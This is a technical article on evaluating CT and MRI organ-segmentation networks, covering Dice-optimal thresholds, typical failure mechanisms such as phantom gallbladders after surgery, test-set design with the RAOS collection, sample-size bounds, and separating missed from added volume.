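Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the voxels with a probability of 0.4, 40% really belong to the organ. The expected overlap between a mask *M* and the true organ is then the sum of the probabilities inside *M*. The expected size of the organ, *V*, is the sum of the probabilities over the whole scan. The Dice score to expect is about

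$$D = \frac{2\sum_{i \in M} p_i}{|M| + V}$$

Call the top of this fraction *A* and the bottom *B*. Adding one more voxel, with probability *p*, changes the score from *A*/*B* to (*A* + 2*p*)/(*B* + 1). A little algebra shows that

$$\frac{A + 2p}{B + 1} > \frac{A}{B} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > \frac{A}{2B} = \frac{D}{2}$$

So adding a voxel improves the score if its probability is more than half the mask's current score, and removing a voxel improves it if its probability is less than half that score. The best possible mask cannot be improved either way, so it contains every voxel with a probability above *D\**/2 and none below it, where *D\** is the best achievable score. Since *D\** cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5.

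Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for the F1 score, which is used to evaluate classifiers and has the same formula as the Dice score. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022), in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, proved it for segmentation masks and showed that the best mask for Dice is never smaller than the best mask for voxel accuracy.

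The effect can be large. Take a region of 100 ml in which every voxel has a probability of 0.4, with a probability of 0 everywhere else. The expected volume of the structure is 40 ml. A threshold of 0.5 returns an empty mask. A mask that covers *v* ml of the region has an expected score of

$$D(v) = \frac{2 \times 0.4\,v}{v + 40}$$

This gives 0.44 for 50 ml and 80/140 = 0.57 for the full 100 ml. The score keeps rising as the mask grows, so the best mask covers the whole region, which is 2.5 times the expected volume. The threshold is half of 0.57, or 0.29, and the probability of 0.4 is above it. One rule gives a volume of 0 ml and the other gives 100 ml, while adding up the probabilities gives 40 ml.

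If the uncertain 100 ml region lies next to 1,000 ml of tissue that is certainly liver, the best achievable score is 0.98 and the threshold is 0.49, so the best mask now leaves the region out. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for small or faint structures, such as a poorly visible tumour, and hardly at all for a large, clear organ.

Nordström and colleagues show that the formula for *D* is exact when the true volume is fixed and only the location is uncertain, and a close approximation when the volume varies little. In the example, the formula is therefore accurate if about 40 ml of the region belongs to the structure, whichever 40 ml that is. If the region is instead a single mass that is either all tumour or all bowel, a 100 ml mask scores 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.4. An empty mask averages 0.6 if it counts as 1 when there is no tumour.

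In *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias*, Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) calculated when a segmentation should include an uncertain region around a core that certainly belongs to the structure. If the region can only belong entirely or not at all, including it becomes the best choice at a probability of 0.5. When they divided the region into 4 or 16 independent parts, the switch came at lower probabilities.

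They also showed that the training loss can cause this behaviour. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output equals the true probability. The Dice loss is lowest when the output is 0 or 1, so a network trained with it tends to output values near 0 or 1 where cross-entropy would have given 0.4. They tested this on 43 stroke patients, using scans from before treatment to predict how much brain tissue would eventually die. A medium-sized U-Net trained with cross-entropy underestimated the mean volume by 23 ml with a threshold of 0.5, but by only 3 ml when they added up its probabilities. With the Dice loss, it overestimated the volume by about 14 ml either way. In a larger network, this overestimate was only 2.5 ml.

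nnU-Net adds the two losses together, so its probabilities should fall somewhere in between, and a high value from it is weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024), neural networks are never perfectly calibrated in practice. It is therefore safer to choose a threshold by trying several on outlined scans than to compute it from the formula.

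### Four mechanisms and the errors they cause

A probability map can show where a network went wrong. The cause is often one of four mechanisms, each of which tends to produce a different kind of error. The last column of the table gives an experiment that can test for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Usual error | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Similar density on both sides of a border | Leakage | Make one of the two organs brighter or darker |
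| Unfamiliar tissue inside the organ | Under-segmentation | Replace the tissue with normal organ density |
| Dependence on position and neighbours | Organ hallucination; lost organs | Mirror the scan, or paint out a neighbour |
| Patch too small to show the surroundings | Fragments | Shift the patches or increase their overlap |

Similar density in neighbouring organs is the most familiar cause of leaks. Where a fatty liver matches the kidney beside it, the network has little more than shape to tell them apart. If raising the kidney's density by 50 HU in the image makes the liver mask retreat, density was the cause. Similar density does not explain every leak, though, because liver masks have also extended into a barium-filled stomach, which is much denser than liver.

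Unfamiliar tissue can leave holes and missing parts in a segmentation, because the network assigns whichever label scores highest, and for a tumour or a collapsed piece of lung that is often background. Hofmanninger and colleagues measured how much of each tumour the lung masks covered in the 318 patients with lung cancer. A tool that uses density thresholds covered 34% on average, and their own U-Net, trained on 231 varied scans, covered 60%. The U-Net still covered less than 5% of the tumour in 37 patients, though the corrupted tumour outlines may account for some of these cases. A lung mask that leaves out the tumour could remove it from the scan before a later program searches for cancer.

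A network's reliance on an organ's position and neighbours can explain why it hallucinates some organs and misses others. If it has learned that the gallbladder lies under the liver, it may label a loop of bowel there as gallbladder, and it may miss an organ that lies outside its usual place. Attempts to counter this include Rickmann and colleagues' HALOS method and organ-transplant augmentation, which pastes organs into other patients' images during training.

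Limited patch context is the mechanism with the least direct evidence. The three-dimensional network of Hémon and colleagues works on patches of 192 by 192 by 256 mm. A patch in the middle of a greatly enlarged organ may contain neither its border nor any neighbour, and the network can then label the same tissue differently in two overlapping patches. A network that works on single slices has even less context. Chen and colleagues trained one that sometimes missed the left ventricle at the tip and base of the heart, even though the ventricle is clearly visible a few slices away. They attributed this to the tiny or complicated cross-sections there, so the lack of context is at most part of the explanation.

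The fragmented kidney masks from MIM fit this mechanism poorly. They came from scans with contrast agent, which suggests that the density of the kidney is a more likely cause than the size of the patch. Moving the patches by half their width would help to distinguish the two. If the gaps move with the patches, the division into patches is the cause.

### Altering the scan: the mirror test

Rassekh's mirror test, in which TotalSegmentator and CADS missed the spleen and gallbladder, is an experiment of this kind. As a control, he ran TotalSegmentator twice on the same unaltered scans. The masks were identical, so any difference in the test comes from the mirroring.

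For paired organs, he took the voxels that each tool found in both runs and counted how many had changed to the label of the opposite side. In both tools, 100% had changed for the kidneys and for the lower lobes of the lungs. The lung result is more revealing because the left and right lungs differ in shape, yet the labels followed the side of the image.

Among unpaired organs, those with a fixed place on one side did worst, and even the liver's Dice score averaged no more than 0.40. TotalSegmentator scored higher on organs that lie near the midline or have a distinctive shape, with 0.75 to 0.79 for the aorta, at least 0.84 for the colon, about 0.90 for the heart and 0.97 for the spinal cord. CADS, the only model that outlines the heart chambers, gave most of the chamber voxels it found the correct label, but it missed 62% to 77% of the chambers' voxels.

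The likely cause is that the networks trained without mirrored images. nnU-Net mirrors training patches by default, but a mirrored left kidney looks like a right kidney while its label is still "left". TotalSegmentator's developers therefore switched mirroring off, and the CADS networks also trained without it. As a result, neither tool's training data is likely to have included a spleen on the right side, apart from any rare patients with reversed organs. An ordinary convolution does not treat an image and its mirror image alike, so a filter can learn that the spine lies on a particular side of the spleen.

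Rassekh did not test the obvious remedy, which is to swap the left and right labels whenever a patch is mirrored. Without a comparison of two networks that differ only in this respect, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The two tools tended to fail on the same scans even more for the duodenum, with a correlation of 0.88, than for the liver. Rassekh takes this to mean that the difficulty lies in the scan rather than the model. However, CADS includes TotalSegmentator's training scans, so the two tools are not independent.

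The study is also limited because it is a single preprint, all its scans come from one institution, and it relies on flipped scans. Rassekh's first rule for judging the results was flawed because it counted lost voxels in the small adrenal glands as confusion between left and right. Before running the last 60 scans, he wrote down a new rule that required a median score below 0.1 for the spleen and below 0.5 for the liver. The results were 0.000 and 0.398.

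Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, ran a controlled training experiment, though on photographs of skin lesions. Many networks pad the edges of an image with zeros to keep the output the same size. The zeros leave a pattern in the feature maps that varies with distance from the border. Most skin lesions lie in the middle of the photograph, so a U-Net trained on the original images learned to label the edges as background and missed lesions there. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network on randomly chosen quarters of the photographs, in which a lesion could lie anywhere, its accuracy no longer depended on distance from the centre.

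Lin and colleagues also tested a network by painting objects out of its test images. Ultrasound images of unborn babies often carry text and measuring marks added by the operator. When these were digitally removed, the mean Dice score for the head fell from 0.77 to 0.71. In 110 video recordings, the mask changed while the operator was adding marks to a frozen picture, although the anatomy was the same. Painting out a neighbouring organ on a CT scan would similarly test whether a network depends on neighbouring organs. However, the editing itself may make a scan look unnatural and affect the network's output, so it is wise to paint out a similar area elsewhere as a comparison.

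### Similar patients in the training data

If the network is confidently wrong on a sound scan, the question is whether its training data included similar patients. Hofmanninger and colleagues made the classic case for examining the data before the network's design. They trained four types of network on four sets of 36 scans each, three from public collections and one from routine care at their hospital. On 62 varied test scans, changing the type of network altered the mean Dice score by at most 0.02. The U-Net scored 0.96 when trained on the routine scans and 0.92 to 0.94 when trained on the public ones.

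That average understates the difference because it includes healthy lungs, on which the U-Net scored 0.97 with every training set. On random hospital scans, it scored 0.92 when trained on the routine set and 0.84 to 0.86 when trained on the public sets. Training on a larger set of 231 scans, with deliberately added cases of fibrosis, injury, tumours and fluid, raised the score to 0.97. An earlier network trained on 743 scans, most of them from a single public collection, scored 0.88. The two networks differ in design, but the comparison suggests that the variety of the scans mattered more than their number.

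The design of a network sometimes matters. Chen and colleagues compared their U-Net with a version that had a quarter as many filters in each layer. On new UK Biobank scans, the Dice score for the heart muscle was 0.88 for the full network and 0.83 for the small one. On the French patients, the scores were 0.81 and 0.66. Hofmanninger's result probably holds for networks that are large enough.

In the French patients, the network also did worse on types of anatomy that were scarce in its training data. Most of the UK Biobank volunteers had healthy hearts, whereas the 100 French patients fell into five equal groups, one with healthy hearts and four with different heart conditions. The mean Dice score for the left ventricle was 0.91 in healthy hearts and 0.84 in hearts with thickened walls. In one of the worst cases, the network drew the thickened wall too thin and the chamber inside it too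 large. The score for the heart muscle was 0.83 in healthy hearts and 0.74 in patients with an abnormal right ventricle, and the network failed badly on one extremely large right ventricle. Over all 100 patients, it underestimated the mass of the left ventricle's muscle by 17 g on average.

Enlargement alone was not always a problem. Patients with a dilated left ventricle had the best score for that chamber, 0.94. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues randomly enlarged and shrank the images during training. Without this scaling, the score for the right ventricle in the French patients fell from 0.750 to 0.596. Random scaling can imitate a bigger heart but not a thickened wall around a small chamber.

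The scanner mattered much less. The network was trained on images from a single Siemens scanner, yet in 599 patients with a narrowed aortic valve it scored 0.85 for the heart muscle on Philips scanners and 0.83 on Siemens scanners. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the shortage of diseased hearts in the training data. This is the most likely explanation, although they did not retrain the network with such hearts to confirm it.

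Training sets have since become far larger, and this has helped most with differences in image appearance. Hémon and colleagues included 2,864 simulated cone-beam CT scans in theirs, which imitate the noisier scans that radiotherapy machines take before treatment. Their network's mean Dice score fell by 0.02 between ordinary CT scans and the matching simulated scans, while other tools' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.18. On 139 real cone-beam scans, their network scored 0.84 and the best of the other tools scored 0.67, although its training set included scans from the same collections.

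Larger training sets have helped less with unusual anatomy. CADS learned from 22,022 CT scans, about 18 times as many as TotalSegmentator, and lost the same organs in the mirror test. It segmented the pancreas somewhat more consistently than TotalSegmentator (0.50 to 0.58, against 0.42 to 0.47), but the portal vein much less consistently. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method for using a network trained on CT to segment MRI, and vice versa. Most of its few remaining clear failures were scans in which disease had changed the shape of an organ. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in patients after surgery. A large collection of mostly typical patients can still contain very few with any particular alteration.

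Someone with access to the network can also look for the fault inside it. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained the same type of network separately on brain scans of adults with tumours, children with tumours, patients from sub-Saharan Africa with tumours, and healthy people. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as the swelling around a tumour. About 59% of the features in the adult network had a match in the children's network, and 43% in the African one. Strengthening or weakening the unmatched features changed the adult network's masks far more than adjusting the matched ones did.

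The adult network labelled far too much tissue as swelling in children, and only 22% of the voxels it labelled that way were correct. Weakening the features for swelling raised the Dice score for that class from 0.39 to 0.74. The children's network missed most of the swelling in adults, and strengthening the features raised the score slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49. Ahmed and colleagues used the reference outlines to choose the size of these changes, so the gains show where the fault lay but not how much improvement a hospital could expect.

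A standard clean-up step, which deletes small disconnected pieces from the mask, raised the score for swelling from 0.39 to 0.60 when the adult network was used on children, but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.22 when the children's network was used on adults.

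## Building a test set that contains altered anatomy

A random sample of scans contains few patients with any one alteration. At the UK Biobank's rate of 3.7%, 100 random scans include about four people without a gallbladder, with a 28% chance of two or fewer. The nnU-Net design that Rickmann and colleagues tested drew a phantom gallbladder in about 26% of people without one, or about 1% of all people scanned. A test on 100 random scans therefore has a 38% chance of producing no phantom gallbladders, and a single one would lower the mean Dice score for the gallbladder by only 0.01.

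An evaluator therefore has to collect cases of altered anatomy on purpose and score them separately. They also have to decide which alterations to include, how to group the patients, who draws the reference outlines, and which conventions the outlines follow.

### Choosing and grouping the patients

The most important alterations to include are those that are common at the hospital and cause errors in the calculation that uses the mask. Candidates from the failures described so far are a missing gallbladder, kidney or lung lobe, a collapsed lung, an enlarged organ, barium, stents and hip replacements. Searching operation records is a quicker way to find such patients than searching the scans. Rickmann and colleagues took past operations from the UK Biobank's database and had a medical expert check them.

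Absent organs are easy to test because the correct mask is empty and nobody has to draw it. Rickmann and colleagues had only 63 scans with full outlines, but they could count how often the network drew a gallbladder in 352 other people who had none. They also ran the network on 600 people who still had a gallbladder, and it missed the organ entirely in about one in ten. A test set needs both kinds of patient, because a network that never drew a gallbladder would make no errors on the 352 people without one.

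Luo and colleagues divided RAOS, their collection of abdominal CT scans, into three groups: no surgery, removal of part of an organ, and removal of a whole organ. Different errors are possible in each group. After partial removal, a mask may extend into the space that the missing part used to fill, whereas a phantom organ can appear only when the whole organ is absent. The groups don't account for disease, so a patient with a huge untreated tumour falls into the no-surgery group. A hospital that sees many such patients needs a separate group for them.

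Each patient should appear only once, because two scans of the same body are not independent evidence. Luo and colleagues kept only the latest scan of each patient. Public collections can also contain duplicates. In a widely used set of pancreas scans, Rassekh found two case numbers that gave identical results in both TotalSegmentator and CADS, which suggests that they contain the same image.

It also helps to take all the groups from the same hospitals. Luo and colleagues trained nnU-Net on their own patients and tested it on BTCV, an older public collection of 30 abdominal CT scans. Over the ten organs outlined in both collections, the model's mean Dice score was 0.87 on their patients without surgery, 0.82 on their patients who had lost a whole organ, and 0.80 on BTCV. Changing the collection therefore lowered the score at least as much as the surgery did, and an evaluator who compared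 ordinary scans from one hospital with scans of operated patients from another could not separate the two effects.

### Drawing the reference outlines

Many public collections start from a network's masks, which experts then correct. This saves much work, but the corrected outlines tend to keep the network's biases wherever the expert saw no clear error, which favours similar networks in the test. Altered anatomy makes the problem worse, because the first masks are least reliable there. For RAOS, a radiation oncologist with more than eight years of experience drew every outline from scratch. A second, with more than 20 years, checked them and discussed doubtful regions with the first, especially in operated patients. The second oncologist did not draw independent outlines, so there is no measure of how much two experts would disagree on an operated abdomen.

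The people outlining the organs have to agree on conventions before they start. Fan and colleagues found that disagreement over how to label the renal pelvis, or gas in stented bile ducts, can be mistaken for an error by the network. The outliners mainly have to decide whether a tumour, cyst, gas or stent counts as part of the organ, and whether the outline of a hollow organ includes its wall. After partial removal of the stomach, they also have to agree on where the stomach ends and the bowel begins.

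Graf, Platzek and colleagues (2024), in *TotalVibeSegmentator*, describe how much such choices can cost. Their network, now called VIBESegmentator, outlines 71 structures on a common type of MRI scan. It includes both the inside of the oesophagus and its muscular wall, and its masks are roughly twice as thick as the reference outlines in AMOS, a public collection of abdominal CT and MRI scans. Its Dice score for the oesophagus on AMOS was 0.51. If one tube lies wholly inside another that is *k* times as wide, the second has *k*² times the volume, and the best possible score is

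$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2}{1 + k^2}$$

This gives 0.51 when *k* is 1.7, so the difference in convention could explain the whole shortfall.

A small difference in where masks place an organ's edge can change the score considerably. On 12 test scans, the network of Graf and colleagues had a mean score of 0.92 over the structures it shared with a competing model, which scored 0.68. They attribute most of the gap to the competing model's masks, which deliberately stop slightly inside each organ's surface to exclude border voxels that contain more than one tissue. The reference outlines for these scans were also made by correcting network masks, which probably favoured Graf and colleagues' network.

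Whether an organ mask should include a tumour depends on its use. A surgeon who plans to remove part of a liver wants the volume of working tissue without the tumour, but a program that searches the liver for cancer needs a mask that includes the tumour. One solution is to outline tumours, cysts, gas and stents separately, so that the evaluator can include or exclude them to match each network's convention before scoring it.

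The names of the structures also need checking. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) trained nnU-Net on AMOS, which has a single label for the prostate and the uterus. They left this label out when testing the network on RAOS because it would have produced false failures.

Exclusion rules can remove the patients the test is meant to cover. *CADS* (2025), which introduced the segmentation tool of that name, leaves out any structure whose reference volume is below 10% of the median for the organ, on the assumption that most of it lies outside the scan. In operated patients, the same rule would drop small remnants. It would also drop every absent organ, whose volume is 0, so phantom organs would go unscored. The paper's treatment of doubtful reference outlines in TotalSegmentator's test data was more careful. It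 excluded those structures at first, but radiologists corrected 72 of them, and both tools were scored again on the corrected outlines to see whether the exclusions had affected the comparison.

### RAOS

RAOS (2024) contains one CT scan from each of 413 patients with abdominal disease, mostly cancer, at two institutions. The scans come from several Siemens scanners, and some used a contrast agent. Each scan has outlines of 17 organs in women and 19 in men. The no-surgery group has 317 patients, the partial-removal group 22 and the organ-removed group 74. In the organ-removed group, each of eight structures is missing in some patients.

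Luo and colleagues trained nnU-Net and six newer networks, all with default settings, on 220 patients, all from the no-surgery group. They tested the networks on 67 other patients from that group and on all the operated patients. They do not explain what they did with the remaining 30 patients in the no-surgery group.

The table gives the mean Dice score over all organs in each test group. The hallucination ratio is the share of absent organs that a network segmented anyway, averaged over the eight structures.

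| Network | No surgery (67) | Partial removal (22) | Organ removed (74) | Hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.806 | 0.63 |
| 3D UX-Net | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.763 | 0.82 |
| TransBTS | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.752 | 0.84 |
| Swin UNETR | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.749 | 0.89 |
| RepUX-Net | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.747 | 0.94 |
| nnFormer | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.757 | 0.60 |
| UNETR | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.90 |

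Every network scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the organ-removed group. The evidence that partial removal lowers scores is much weaker. Luo and colleagues write that all the networks got worse after surgery, but 3D UX-Net, RepUX-Net and UNETR scored as well in the partial-removal group as in the no-surgery group. Nearly a third of nnU-Net's 0.025 drop comes from the head of the left thigh bone, where its score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The other six networks scored between 0.88 and 0.92 there in every group. With only 22 patients, a few bad masks can move the mean this much, and the cause may have nothing to do with the surgery.

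### What absent organs do to the mean

The score for the organ-removed group combines how well a network outlines organs that are present with how often it draws organs that are absent. The gallbladder is the clearest example. nnU-Net's gallbladder score fell from 0.81 in the no-surgery group to 0.55 in the organ-removed group, the largest fall for any organ. Adhikary and colleagues counted the outlined organs in RAOS and found a gallbladder in only 34 of the 74 patients in the organ-removed group. nnU-Net's hallucination ratio of 0.68 implies that it drew a gallbladder in 27 of the other 40 patients and correctly drew none in 13.

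Luo and colleagues do not state how they scored absent organs, but they took their hallucination measure from Rickmann and colleagues, who give 1 for an empty mask and 0 for any phantom. If they used the same rule for the Dice score, the mean score *d* on the 34 gallbladders that were present follows from

$$\frac{13 \times 1 + 27 \times 0 + 34\,d}{74} = 0.547$$

This gives *d* = 0.81, the same as in patients without surgery, so nnU-Net's whole drop in score came from drawing gallbladders that were absent. The same calculation for RepUX-Net and UNETR, which drew a gallbladder in every patient who had none, gives 0.74 and 0.65 on the remaining gallbladders, close to the 0.76 and 0.68 they scored in patients without surgery. If Luo and colleagues had left out the absent gallbladders, nnU-Net's mean for the group would have been 0.82 instead of 0.81.

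The gallbladder, prostate and seminal vesicles account for half of nnU-Net's fall of 0.061 between the no-surgery and organ-removed groups. Some of the rest is lower accuracy on organs that are present. For example, the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel, is outlined in all 163 test patients, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.65. It lies beside the gallbladder, and Luo and colleagues note that scores fell mostly for organs that surgeons had removed and for neighbouring organs. However, Adhikary and colleagues found that their network missed about the same share of present organs in each of the three groups.

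Absent organs probably also affect the no-surgery scores, because women have no prostate. In that group, RepUX-Net's prostate score was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.41, and nnU-Net's was 0.93. Many scores of 0 would produce a spread as wide as RepUX-Net's. The prostate and seminal vesicles account for about three quarters of nnU-Net's lead over 3D UX-Net in the no-surgery group.

The mean hallucination ratio also needs care because it weights every structure equally, so the three patients without a left kidney count as much as the 40 without a gallbladder. nnFormer has the best mean ratio, 0.60 against 0.63 for nnU-Net, because it correctly drew no left kidney in one of those three patients. If it had drawn one, its mean ratio would have been 0.64. nnU-Net did better on the gallbladder, with a ratio of 0.68 against 0.78 for nnFormer.

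Some of the counts behind the ratios are unclear. Adhikary and colleagues found 11 patients without a right kidney, but 11 patients cannot produce the ratios of 0.33 and 0.75 that Luo and colleagues report for that organ. Adhikary and colleagues also found a left adrenal gland outlined in every patient, although Luo and colleagues report a ratio of 1.00 for that gland in all seven networks. The ratio also does not measure the size of the phantoms. One reviewer asked for images of the failures in the published peer reviews of Luo and colleagues, but the paper includes none.

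These flaws affect the ranking of the networks more than the main result. The best network drew a gallbladder in about two thirds of the patients who had none, and two of the seven drew one every time. These rates are much higher than in Rickmann and colleagues' test, perhaps because their training scans included some people without a gallbladder, whereas the RAOS training scans came only from patients who had not had surgery.

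### Newer networks and resected anatomy

As of December 2026, no CT foundation model (a large network trained on many kinds of scan for many tasks) seems to have a published hallucination rate on RAOS. Tests of these models are large but rarely include absent organs. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) describes HoloCT, which Xie, Li and colleagues developed and tested on 195,921 CT scans. Its mean Dice score over 272 kinds of structure and lesion was 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of 82 nnU-Nets that they trained separately for each collection. But they scored organ masks only on scans that contained the organ, so segmenting a kidney where there was none could not lower the score. For lesion detection, they did include scans without the lesion, and the same could be done for organs.

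*ReSeg* (2026) used seven public collections to test a method that segments abdominal organs without retraining. Its CT scans came from BTCV, AMOS and WORD, none of which groups patients by surgery. *An Enhanced Pyramid Feature Network Based on Long-Range Dependencies* (2025) includes RAOS among its seven collections. A single average over RAOS would reveal little about how surgery affects segmentation, so results should be reported separately for its three groups.

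The most direct recent evidence is still Amini and Klein's 2025 test of three tools on resected and collapsed lungs, although none of the tools is a foundation model. In 2026, Adhikary and colleagues tested an nnU-Net on all 163 RAOS test patients, but they evaluated it only on organs that were present.

Anyone who tests a new model on RAOS should first check whether the model was trained on WORD, an earlier collection of 150 abdominal CT scans. A small part of RAOS comes from WORD, so some of the test patients may also be in the model's training data.

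### How many patients are enough

Suppose a network handles all *n* patients in a group correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound, and for more than about 20 patients it is close to 3/*n*.

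| Patients tested without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a random set of 100 scans includes four people without a gallbladder, a network that fails in half of such patients could still produce correct masks for all four. Even perfect masks for all 22 patients in the partial-removal group of RAOS would not show with 95% confidence that a network fails in fewer than 13% of similar patients. With 30 patients, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% if the network never fails and 15% if it fails once.

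The required sample size applies to each alteration separately. To show that a network draws the removed organ in fewer than 5% of patients after gallbladder removal and in fewer than 5% after kidney removal, an evaluator needs 59 patients of each kind and no failures. At the UK Biobank's rate, finding 59 people without a gallbladder would take about 1,600 randomly chosen scans, so searching operation records is worthwhile.

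Showing that a network is bad takes fewer patients than showing that it is reliable. nnU-Net segmented a gallbladder in 27 of 40 patients who had none. The 95% interval for that error rate is roughly 52% to 80%, and even the low end would be unacceptable.

The bound assumes that the patients are a random sample of those with the alteration. If the evaluator picked the most difficult ones, the measured failure rate will be too high for the rest. The network's overall failure rate can be estimated by averaging the groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of the hospital's patients. Without this weighting, a test set in which half the patients have had surgery would greatly exaggerate the number of failures.

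### Finding hard cases by comparing two networks

Searching operation records will not find patients with an unusually large spleen or an unnoticed horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at their lower ends). A second network can help find these patients. The evaluator runs both networks on a large set of scans without reference outlines, calculates the Dice score between the two masks for each organ, and inspects the scans with the lowest scores.

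Graf and colleagues ran a late version of VIBESegmentator and an older network for abdominal organs on 1,000 MRI scans, then reviewed 40 in which at least one organ's score was more than two standard deviations below the mean. They counted a mask as faulty if at least 10% of the organ was missing or wrongly added. The older network produced faulty masks in 35 of the 40 scans and VIBESegmentator in 12. Both had trouble with horseshoe kidneys and with cysts in the liver and kidneys, and both outlined only part of very large kidneys and spleens. Four scans had an error in the MRI signal that swapped fat and water.

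The review took only 40 inspections to find these 12 failures among 1,000 scans. VIBESegmentator's failure rate over all 1,000 scans is therefore at least 1.2%, and it could be higher because nobody inspected the other 960. The rate of 12 in 40 does not apply to the full set because those 40 scans were chosen for disagreement.

The comparison will miss a mistake that both networks make in the same way. Since 12 and 35 add up to 47, both networks were at fault in at least seven of the 40 reviewed scans, and they could have failed together in others without disagreeing enough for review. The risk is greatest when networks share training data. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six free CT tools and sent every structure with less than 90% agreement for visual review, but five of the six were trained on TotalSegmentator's training scans. If all the tools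 outline a lobe that has been removed, as the three in Amini and Klein's study usually did, the method will not flag the scan.

Giebeler and colleagues used the region on which all six tools agreed as the standard for comparison. If one tool misses half of an organ, the shared region shrinks to the other half, and the faulty tool gets the best score. They reviewed only 18 scan series from four patients, too few to include much unusual anatomy. Some tools produced invalid masks for vertebrae and ribs, while the lung masks agreed very well.

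Scans found this way belong in a test set only if they are kept out of training. Graf and colleagues corrected the failed segmentations, added them to the training data and repeated the comparison on another 1,000 scans. The retrained network handled cysts and unusual sizes better and failed only in extreme cases, although additional or displaced organs remained a known weakness. A hospital that wants to both improve and test a network has to divide its hard cases between training and testing.

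Selecting scans on which networks A and B disagree also biases comparisons between products, because at least one of the two probably failed on each scan. A third network will look better against them than it should, so a fair comparison also needs cases from operation records or a random sample.

### Simulated resections

A simulated resection is a scan edited to remove an organ and fill the gap with something that looks like the surrounding tissue. The correct mask is known without an expert, rare operations become as easy to study as common ones, and the original scan serves as a control for the edited one. If a network still draws a gallbladder where the gallbladder used to be, it is probably relying on position and neighbours, as Rassekh's mirrored scans showed for the spleen and liver.

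Simulated gallbladder removal is more realistic than simulated kidney removal. Rickmann and colleagues point out that removing a gallbladder usually leaves the rest of the anatomy unchanged, whereas removing the much larger kidney leaves a space into which other organs can shift. Patients who lose a kidney may also have had cancer that has spread elsewhere. A simulation that erases the kidney and fills the space with fat contains no displaced bowel that a network could mistake for a kidney. It also lacks scars, surgical clips and fluid unless someone adds them.

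Editing an organ out of a scan, like painting out any structure, can leave traces that disturb the network, but these traces could also help it detect that the organ is missing. Rickmann and colleagues criticise an earlier method for detecting missing organs on CT because its developers had to tune it on simulated scans, which makes it vulnerable when real scans differ from the simulated ones.

Simulations also do not add patients. Removing five different organs from each of 20 scans gives 100 images of only 20 patients, so the bound for 100 independent patients does not apply. Even with 100 separate patients, the bound would apply to the failure rate on simulated surgery, not real surgery. A hospital can check how well the simulation predicts real failures by running the network on real and simulated cases of the same operation. Gallbladder removal is the obvious operation to start with,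 because real cases are common enough to give a reliable failure rate. If the real and simulated rates differ widely, there is little reason to trust simulated results for rarer operations.

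## Scoring the errors

The Dice score measures how much a mask differs from the reference outline, but not in which direction. Take a kidney of 200 ml and three masks of it. The first contains 160 ml, all of it kidney, because the network missed part of the organ. The second contains the whole kidney and 50 ml of the tissue around it. The third has the right volume, 200 ml, but lies slightly to one side, so it misses 22 ml of kidney and includes 22 ml of something else. All three get the same score:

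$$\frac{2\times 160}{160+200} = \frac{2\times 200}{250+200} = \frac{2\times 177.8}{200+200} = 0.889$$

Rewriting the formula shows why. Let *A* be the mask and *B* the reference outline. The false-negative volume, *V*<sub>FN</sub>, is the part of the organ that the mask misses, and the false-positive volume, *V*<sub>FP</sub>, is the tissue that it wrongly includes. Then

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 1 - \frac{V_{FN} + V_{FP}}{|A| + |B|}$$

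Only the sum of the two errors enters the formula, so missing tissue and extra tissue can produce the same result.

### Missed and added volume

Three simple ratios separate the two errors:

$$\text{missed fraction} = \frac{V_{FN}}{|B|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{volume error} = \frac{|A| - |B|}{|B|}$$

| | 160 ml, inside the kidney | 250 ml, containing the kidney | 200 ml, off to one side |
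|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| False-negative volume | 40 ml | 0 ml | 22 ml |
| False-positive volume | 0 ml | 50 ml | 22 ml |
| Missed fraction | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| Precision | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Volume error | −20% | +25% | 0% |

A bad mask can score well on any one of these ratios. A mask that covers the entire abdomen has a missed fraction of 0%, and a mask of a single correct voxel has a precision of 100%, so the two ratios should be reported together. A surgeon planning a liver resection cares about the volume error, but it is 0% for the third mask, which is wrong in two places. *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* (2026), which describes the scoring rules of a segmentation competition, gives the same warning about volume error. The competition also used the absolute value of the volume error, which removes the difference between a mask that is too small and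 one that is too large. Signed errors keep that difference but can cancel when averaged over patients. For example, the first two masks in the table have a mean volume error of +2.5%.

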